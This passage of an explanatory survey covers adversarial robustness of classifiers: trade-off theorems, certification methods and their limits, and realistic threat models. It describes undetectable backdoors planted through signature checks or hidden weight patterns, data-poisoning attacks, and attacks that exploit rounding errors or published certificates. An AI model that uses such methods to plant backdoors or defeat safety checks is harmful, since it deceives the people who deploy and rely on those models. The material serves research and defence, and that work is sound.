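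- Each weak feature is the label times 0.03, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. The average of all 10,000 has noise of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can turn each 0.03 into −0.03, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of 2.

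No other classifier escapes this problem. Suppose one has a clean accuracy of 99%.

1. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs. The classifier makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it gets at most a fifth of the misleading ones wrong. On the rest, it must side with the weak features.
2. The attacker reverses the weak features. The 95% of inputs whose strong feature was correct now look exactly like misleading inputs of the other class.
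3. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of them right, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

A classifier that used only the strong feature would have 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the argument applies to every possible classifier.

The trade-off arises because the classes overlap, in the sense that an attacked input looks just like a genuine one from the other class. Yang and colleagues reply that the trade-off is avoidable if image classes are separated. They blame training methods for the accuracy lost in practice, since robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers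 that work on new data, and stresses that the amount of training data matters.

The reply is logically convincing, but a robust classifier can still require more data than an ordinary one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that, even for separated classes, the data needed for a robust linear classifier can grow with the number of values in each input in cases where the data needed for an ordinary one does not.

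### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that something like the weak features exists in photographs. They define a feature f as any function that computes a number from an input x. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if it still points towards the correct label after the worst permitted change δ:

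E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, including fragile ones that meet the first condition but not the second. To find out whether CIFAR-10 has such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick a class at random, such as "cat". Alter the image slightly until the network classifies it as a cat.
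3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog. Do the same for every training image.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabeled images only.
5. Test it on ordinary, correctly labeled images.

The new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. The altered images may have looked very slightly more like cats, so the network could have learned partly from visible shapes. In a second version, every dog image received the same wrong label, and likewise for the other classes, so anything the network learned from visible shapes would have lowered its score. It still got 43.7% right. This is strong evidence that the tiny changes contain patterns that also occur in real cat pictures. It also explains why adversarial examples often transfer between networks, since different networks learn similar patterns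 from similar data.

The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could not learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile patterns are useful, arguing that if they were as good as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise because a network packs more features into its internal values than they can hold separately.

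Fragile features do not make adversarial examples unavoidable either. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task that has a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. Ordinary training misses it because a fragile classifier scores just as well on unaltered data, but adversarial training finds the robust one.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues favor the third explanation, that computation is the obstacle. They constructed a task on which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists but is extremely hard to find:

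1. Take two distributions of a single number that agree with the normal distribution in their mean, variance and many further moments, but concentrate on different values.
2. Choose a few secret directions in a space of d dimensions. Along them, one class follows the first distribution and the other class follows the second. In all other directions, both classes are plain normal noise.
3. Add one more coordinate, which is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second.

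A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using the extra coordinate, but an attacker who can change that coordinate by more than ρ can erase the difference between them. Someone who knew the secret directions could ignore the coordinate and classify robustly, because the classes are far apart along those directions. A learner has to find the directions first, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that this takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that uses the data only through averages, known as statistical queries. Most training methods, including gradient descent, work this way.

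A learner with unlimited computing power could solve this task with a number of examples proportional to d, so data are not the obstacle. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) later constructed a task that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, is hard for every efficient algorithm.

Both tasks are artificial, and Bubeck and colleagues call extending the result to natural data the most important open question. Human vision does not settle that question, because it shows only that a robust classifier can run efficiently. The classifier in their task would also run efficiently once somebody knew the secret directions, but finding it is hard. People owe their vision to evolution as well as to their own experience, so it does not show that a robust classifier is easy to learn.

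Recent theorems have made more progress on the second explanation, about data. They rely on the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Omar Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that a learner can be robust whenever this dimension is finite, but the amount of data in their proof could grow exponentially with the dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces this to linear growth by using bagging, which combines classifiers trained on random samples of the data. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) reached the best possible rate. The paper reports that its main technical ideas emerged from extended work with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

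These results settle a long-standing question about how much data robust learning needs in general. They don't bound the computation required or the number of photographs needed to train a particular deep network, whose VC dimension can be enormous. They also don't show whether natural images resemble the hard tasks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends the geometric approach to a common type of image network, but with random weights instead of trained ones.

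### Why detection is not much easier

If classifying altered images correctly is so difficult, a defender might settle for rejecting them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this gains at most a factor of two in the budget. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and, for every change up to ε, either rejects the altered image or still labels it correctly. We can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2:

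1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original image x, which is within ε/2 of the input. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct. A similar construction turns a classifier robust to ε/2 into a detector robust to ε.

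Searching every nearby image is far too slow to be practical, but the theorem is still useful for judging claims about detectors, because it converts a detection result into a classification result that can be compared with the best known classifiers. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. This implies that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors had similarly implausible implications, and other researchers had already broken several of those 12.

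This does not strictly refute the claims, since a slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely because lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. Results with proofs fit the theorem well. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The theorem does not cover attacks with stickers or patches, because it requires a true distance metric and the usual measure of their size is not one.

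### Backdoors that no test can find

All the results so far assume that whoever trained the classifier was honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can add a backdoor using a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature:

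1. Treat the main part of each application as a message, and its least significant digits as a possible signature.
2. Add a check to the classifier. If the signature is valid, approve the loan. Otherwise, return the honest classifier's answer.
3. To get an application approved, sign it with the secret key and write the signature into those digits.

Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the honest and backdoored classifiers differ. Accuracy tests and attacks such as PGD will not reveal the backdoor, although a careful reader of the code might notice the signature check.

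A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight. It applies to simple networks whose first layer has random weights. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but draws those weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then reverses the network's answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

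The theorem implies that no efficient program can certify that honestly trained networks of this type withstand changes as large as the secret vector. Such a program could not certify a backdoored network, where every input has an adversarial example, so it would tell the two kinds of network apart, which the theorem shows no efficient program can do.

The bank still has some protection. It can demand proof that the company ran the training correctly, as long as the bank also controls the random numbers. It can also average the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input. This removes the effect of small changes, but it lowers accuracy and may not help if the company has prepared a larger change. Further training is less reliable because any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, as Goldwasser and colleagues show. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not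 Cryptographic* (2026) argues that the more common backdoors, which attackers plant by poisoning the training data, lack this cryptographic protection.

### What this means for a classifier in use

The theorems rule out some assurances for anyone who runs a classifier. A company cannot establish by testing alone that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. A vendor who says that a detector withstands changes of 8/255 is also making a claim about classification at 4/255, and should have to defend that claim too. If a classifier often mislabels noisy photographs, many of those photographs must be close to an error, and a defence can change that only by reducing the error rate.

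None of the theorems gives a useful upper limit on robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, let alone for malware detection, where an attacker adds working code and the distance between feature vectors matters little. Mangal and colleagues argue that, when classes are separated, a classifier could in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify. Certifying an arbitrary network exactly is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but engineers can choose networks that are easier to certify.

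## What does a robustness certificate guarantee?

Computing a robustness certificate for a linear classifier takes one division, but deep networks need more elaborate methods. Researchers call a method *sound* if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the budget. A *complete* method also produces an adversarial example for every input it does not certify. Complete methods can be too slow to use on large networks. The faster methods in common use are incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify a robust input.

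### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network with a range that is sure to contain it. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score s = h₁ − h₂

A positive score means class A. The input (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 0.8, and the attacker may change each input value by up to ε.

1. Write down the range of each input.
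2. For each hidden unit, combine the ends of those ranges that make its sum smallest, then those that make it largest.
3. Apply max(0, ·) to both results.
4. Do the same for the score. If the lower end is above zero, the input has a certificate.

| Quantity | No change | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
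| h₂ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 |
| s | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

With ε = 0.1 the score cannot fall below 0.4, so the input has a certificate. With ε = 0.25 the method gives a lower bound of −0.2 and cannot certify the input, even though the lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.35, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.85. This error grows from layer to layer, so the intervals of an ordinary deep network soon become too wide to prove anything.

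Developers therefore train networks to keep the intervals narrow. Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since PGD may miss the worst change, while training on intervals minimizes an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines the two. It trains a second network to imitate how an adversarially trained "teacher" network responds to adversarial examples, and another term in the loss penalizes wide intervals. The paper then certifies the second network with a slower, complete verifier, which computes tighter bounds and, where those are not enough, splits the problem into cases. The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ were as follows:

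| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| Second network | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and has a certificate for. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The second network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.8% and 36.7%. The teacher's could be anywhere up to 42.0%, because the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The teacher may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. The second network's accuracy on unaltered images is 20 percentage points lower than the teacher's.

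### Lipschitz bounds

A function F is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

For a classifier, F(x) is the list of class scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to turn a known L into a certificate for ℓ2 changes:

1. Bound how far each layer can stretch a change. A linear layer stretches it by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and max(0, ·) does not stretch it at all.
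2. Multiply these factors to get L.
3. Run the network once and subtract the second-highest score from the highest. This difference is the margin.
4. Divide the margin by √2 · L. The √2 appears because an attacker can lower one score while raising the other.

If the two scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. In an ordinary network, the product in step 2 is too large for the certificate to be useful. If each of twenty layers could double the size of a change, L would be 2²⁰, or about a million, and a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 0.000007.

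Engineers avoid this by building networks from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so that L = 1. Training must also produce large margins, because a network with a small L can still score its classes almost equally. A large margin is no use without a small L. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 but changes its answer after a perturbation of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

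The requirement rules out some of the best designs, including those that use attention, the central operation of a transformer, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution (with the image wrapping around at its edges) preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly also reversing its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts and length-preserving matrices, and scaled the resulting network to two billion parameters.

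### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, runs the classifier on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The answer is the class with the most votes. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. No change smaller than

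r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

in ℓ2 distance can then alter the answer of the smoothed classifier. Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The formula holds for the following reason:

1. An attacker who changes the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote cannot change abruptly.
2. Class A loses votes fastest if the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. If that boundary is at distance d, then pA = Φ(d/σ) before the change and Φ((d − ‖δ‖)/σ) after it. Φ⁻¹(pA) has fallen by ‖δ‖/σ.
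3. With any other classifier, Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by no more than this. By the same argument, Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by no more than ‖δ‖/σ.
4. Class A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives r.

For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

This certificate does not cover the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10. A change of 8/255 to each of an image's 3,072 values has an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. The certified radius of 0.64 rules out a successful ℓ∞ attack only up to about 3/255. To reach 1.74 with the same σ, the original classifier would have to assign the winning class to all but about 1 in 4,000 noisy copies. More noise would also increase the radius, but only if the classifier can still recognize the image.

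Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so it must be estimated. The usual procedure draws noisy copies of the input to find the winning class, then draws a fresh set to calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with confidence 1 − α. If the bound is too low, the classifier abstains. The certificate is therefore wrong with probability at most α. With α = 0.001, we would expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 certified images.

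The number of copies also limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all vote for the same class and α = 0.001, the lower limit for pA is 0.993, and the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed 1.23. A radius of 1.74 would require a unanimous vote of about 27,000 copies. The copies can run in parallel, but they take so much computation in total that, according to Mangal and colleagues, researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images.

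Several groups are trying to make certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speedup and a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. The new method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input, so the comparison is fair only if the proof also accounts for the approximation's error.

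### How much can researchers certify?

The table gives leading results from 2026, except for the 8/255 row, which comes from SortNet, an older Lipschitz network. The third column makes the budgets comparable by showing how much an attacker could change every value in the image at once, assuming 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet.

| Images | Budget | Same change to every value | Certified accuracy | Method |
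|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2/255 | 65.1% | Intervals and a verifier |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 40.4% | Lipschitz |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 81.7% | Lipschitz |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 1.9/255 | 55.8% | Lipschitz |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 44.3% | Smoothing |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.09/255 | 41.2% | Lipschitz |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 0.66/255 | 22.4% | Lipschitz |
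| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 32.7% | Smoothing |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2 | 1.3/255 | 24.8% | Smoothing |

The first result is from Melis and colleagues, who also list SortNet's result. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits 8/255 from one of its comparisons because Lipschitz methods have long been the best at that budget. The ℓ2 Lipschitz results are from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing results are from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

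At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is 40.4%, while the best adversarially trained networks are about 74% accurate under attack. Some of this gap may be due to attacks that nobody has found yet, but much of it is probably real robustness that no method can prove. The certified networks also do worse on unaltered images. The Lipschitz network with 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet classifies 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, and the version trained for a radius of 1 classifies 41.0% correctly.

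Smoothing does much better on ImageNet. An older result, which Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) cite in *RS-Del*, reached 71% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 127/255, more than three times the radius at which the Lipschitz network reaches 41.2%. However, a Lipschitz certificate takes only one run of the network and has no sampling error. More data and larger networks are still improving the Lipschitz approach. On CIFAR-10, synthetic images and a network twice the size raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 81.7%.

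### Certificates for malware and network traffic

An ℓp norm does not suit files because inserting one byte at the start of a program moves every later byte, and a byte cannot change by a fraction. Huang and colleagues therefore count edits, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single byte. Their smoothing method, RS-Del, deletes each byte of a file with a fixed probability instead of adding noise, then runs a malware detector on what is left. It repeats this about a thousand times and takes a vote on the results.

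Random deletion can protect against insertions because it can remove the inserted bytes. An edit affects the vote only if random deletion leaves some trace of it. Suppose each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion and the attacker inserts r bytes. With probability 0.995ʳ, all the inserted bytes disappear, and the detector receives an input it could have received without the attack. If the original vote was unanimous, the attacker can change at most the remaining share, 1 − 0.995ʳ. This share stays below half up to r = 138, so no file can have a certified radius above 138 bytes at this setting with an ordinary majority vote. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements.

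In a test on Windows malware, the median radius was 137 bytes, and certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. Clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes increased the median radius to 688 bytes but reduced clean accuracy to 83.7%. On a second dataset, clean accuracy fell further, from 98.9% to 86.9%, for a median radius of only 68 bytes.

A radius of 128 bytes covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ variants of a 10-kilobyte file, far more than anyone could test. Yet 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the test. Huang and colleagues argue that small edits matter because in a widely used set of hand-written detection rules, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. Small edits can therefore defeat such rules, but attackers can also make larger ones. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and four went well beyond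 the certified distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) makes this criticism of RS-Del and names attacks that exceed its radius.

RS-Del still reduced the success rate of most of the attacks, though without a guarantee at those distances. A defender can also set the vote so that a small minority is enough to classify a file as malicious. This raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. It weakened the guarantee for harmless files, but attackers seldom want those blocked.

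Other designs use knowledge of what attackers can do. Huang and colleagues cite monotonic detectors, in which adding a feature can never lower the malware score. Transplanting any amount of harmless code into malware does not help it evade such a detector, as long as the additions do not remove or hide a feature. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that every robust detector can be decomposed into a specific structure, and reports that detectors built on this structure lose little accuracy. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to groups of file features instead. Its certificates are harder to interpret, because their limits apply to changes in feature space and a single edit to a program may alter many features.

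For network traffic, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) restricts its certificate to features an attacker can control. The certified ℓ2 radii are 0.05 and 0.15. The paper acknowledges that its assumed attacker, who can change each feature by 0.05, can make changes of up to about 0.19 to 0.26 in ℓ2, so the certificate does not fully cover that attacker.

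### When the program does not match the proof

The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) found adversarial examples inside certified distances by exploiting rounding errors. The attack moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary until it reaches the edge of the computed radius. It then tries many nearby inputs, which may differ only in the thirteenth decimal place, until one changes the classifier's answer.

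The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of MNIST digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. These figures include changes whose size is within the radius when computed with ordinary software. When Jin and colleagues bounded the true size instead, the attack succeeded less often, but it still worked on some inputs, which a certificate is supposed to rule out.

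Rounding errors are sometimes large enough to matter. In some of the experiments, subtracting 0.1 from every radius did not stop the attack. An error of 0.0000000000001 matters little, because an adversarial example that far inside the radius is hardly more dangerous than one just outside it. The remedy is to compute a range for every result and always round its ends outwards, so that the range contains the true value.

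Ordinary programming choices can cause larger errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that attackers could exploit earlier software for Lipschitz certificates. Many such programs use power iteration to estimate how far a layer can stretch a change in its input. The estimate approaches the right value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. An estimate of 0.8 instead of 1, for example, inflates every radius by 25%. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and had a computer check that the code itself meets its specification.

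### Does certification end the contest?

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is a way out of the cycle in which researchers publish defences and others break them. Unlike a measured robust accuracy, a sound certificate holds even against attacks not yet invented, which is an advantage given the record of broken defences. If the software is correct, no future attack within 8/255 will reduce SortNet's robust accuracy below 40.4% on those test images.

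Attackers can still try changes that fall outside the budget a certificate covers. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), Andrew Cullen, Paul Montague and colleagues argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. The critics know the methods well. One of them, Benjamin Rubinstein, also co-wrote *RS-Del* and the study of rounding errors.

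A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a classifier gave the same class to 75% of noisy copies of every input, randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify that class for every input with a radius of 0.34, even though the classifier would be useless. Researchers avoid this problem on a test set by counting only correct answers, but a system in use has no correct labels to check its answers against.

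A certificate also does not show whether someone has altered the input. Suppose the original image has a certified radius of 0.3 and an attacker changes it by 1.0, which is enough to make the classifier predict the wrong class. The classifier may well certify that wrong prediction too. It receives only the altered image, so it cannot measure how far the attacker has moved it.

This objection is correct, but although a certificate cannot show whether an input was attacked, it does prove that an attacker who stayed within the budget did not change the answer. If an input has a certificate for ε, every input within ε of it gets the same answer, including the unaltered original if the attacker stayed within that budget. The position paper accepts that this guarantee holds when the attacker's budget is known, but a defender who cannot justify the budget cannot rely on it.

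Some systems apply this check to every input and withhold an answer when it fails. With such a check, a classifier with 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 would answer only 40.4% of ordinary images correctly, and would refuse the rest or get them wrong. An attacker may also cause refusals, because moving an image by ε can reduce its certified radius. Only images with a radius of at least 2ε are sure to keep both their answer and their certificate.

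### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A published certificate tells an attacker where not to look. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack on this idea:

1. Read the certified radius of the current input. No adversarial example lies within it, so take a step that ends outside it.
2. Repeat, staying outside all the regions already certified for the original class, until the class changes.
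3. Read the certified radius of the adversarial example. Every point within it has the same wrong class, so move back towards the original by almost that distance.
4. Repeat the third step to make the change as small as possible.

If the first adversarial example is 2.0 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker can move directly back to a distance of just over 1.5. This method found the smallest change more often than other attacks did, and its median change was over 10% smaller.

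The attack doesn't break any certificate, since every successful change is larger than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret, which would help against an attacker who sees only the classifier's outputs but would do little against one who has a copy of the classifier and can compute the certificates. The attack also helps researchers, because a small successful change shows how much room remains between the certified radius and the true one.

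### From a test set to a deployed system

Certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample, even if the certificate for each image is exact. On 500 images, a certified accuracy of 33% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. More importantly, the estimate applies to future inputs only if they resemble the test set, and the files a malware detector receives soon will not. A certificate for a new malicious file may then prove that the detector will keep classifying it as harmless after small edits.

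Some newer methods save computation by weakening the guarantee for individual inputs. For example, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates with a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over the distribution of test inputs. That may be enough to estimate a classifier's overall performance. It is much less suitable for security, because certificates could fail often on one rare kind of input without affecting the average much, and an attacker can choose to send that kind.

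A claim about a deployed system also has to match the attacker's abilities. The position paper points out that an ℓp certificate is unlikely to cover a rotated image, and that an attacker may succeed with a change that is small in a different norm. It also warns that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections. The paper does not measure how often this happens, and Mangal and colleagues note that few practitioners use certified defences. Still, the position paper reasonably recommends presenting a certificate together with the attacks it covers, the size of change it allows and the data on which researchers tested it.

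Buyers would also need to know how much computation a certificate requires. The position paper finds that researchers rarely compare the methods' computing requirements. An annual competition for neural network verifiers measures speed under equal conditions, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks, so a company choosing among the three approaches has no common test of speed.

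## Do attack papers overstate the danger?

Researchers have tested many defences too weakly, and some critics say they also test attacks under conditions that are too easy. An attack's reported success rate depends on what the experiment allows the attacker to know and do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry about who could reach a system's data, send it inputs and see its outputs. Each of the six kinds of attack they considered, including poisoning and evasion, was possible against some of these systems. But research papers often let the attacker alter more of the training data or send more queries than these systems would allow.

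Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through personal contacts and social media, so their survey is only a rough guide to industry. Other researchers have rerun published attacks under more realistic conditions.

### Poisoned training images

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, retested attacks that make an image classifier mislabel one chosen photograph, or any photograph that carries a small patch. The attacker adds slightly altered images to the training data, with labels that look correct to a person. In the feature collision attack, someone who wants a photograph t of an airplane classified as a frog starts with a frog picture b and searches for the image x that minimizes

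‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image x, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the representation of x similar to that of the airplane, and the second keeps x looking like the frog. A network trained on x with the label "frog" may then label the airplane a frog too.

Under roughly the original conditions, four such attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials for each. When they used the most common training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped the images, as most developers do, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and that of another attack, convex polytope, fell from 88% to 19%. When they mirrored the airplane photograph, feature collision worked only 7% of the time.

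They also compared six attacks under the same conditions, limiting each change to 8/255 and training the networks from scratch. The attacker could poison 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 250 in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Attack | Roughly original conditions | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% | 0% |
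| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not tested | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | Not tested | 26% | 32% |

The four older attacks almost stopped working, but the two newer ones, both from 2020, did not. The 44% may be partly due to the choice of network, because the TinyImageNet victim had the same architecture as the attacker's own model. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the attacks pose no practical threat but that some recent ones are concerning. The limit of 8/255 may also be too strict for a real attacker, since nobody looks at every picture in a collection of millions.

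### Poisoning a model trained on phones

In federated learning, a company trains a shared model on its users' devices without collecting their data:

1. The server sends the current model to a small random selection of phones.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns an update, the resulting change in the parameters.
3. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the model.

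An attacker can feed mislabeled data to some phones (data poisoning) or take over the phones' software and send any update they choose (model poisoning). *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks that aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. Earlier papers on such attacks assumed the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the devices. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

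Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of phones for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. In a system with a billion phones, even 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, buying that many would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would still have to break into them and keep them running undetected. Someone with that much access could make money more directly, for instance by stealing passwords.

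At these levels, with plain averaging, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2 percentage points on three datasets, and model poisoning lowered it by 4 to 10. For one dataset, of handwritten characters, the paper's results section gives different figures of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. A simple defence called norm bounding scales any update u longer than a limit τ down to τ · u/‖u‖. With this defence, accuracy fell by less than 1 point even when the attacker controlled 1% of the phones.

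The results for plain averaging need more caution. One update multiplied by 10²⁰ can ruin the average, and the model survives mainly because the server rarely picks a compromised phone. If the server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01% of all phones are compromised, it picks a compromised one about once in 200 rounds. The reported accuracy is the highest that the model reached in any round, so it would stay high even if a later update ruined the model. A company would have to notice the damage and restore an earlier version. Norm bounding prevents such damage by limiting the influence of each update.

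*Back to the Drawing Board* bases its limits of 0.1% and 0.01% on surveys and discussions among experts. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which runs such systems, so they were well placed to judge, but outsiders cannot easily check the figures. The paper's experiments also leave out backdoors and attacks on particular inputs, which may need far less influence over the model.

### Attacks on a hidden classifier

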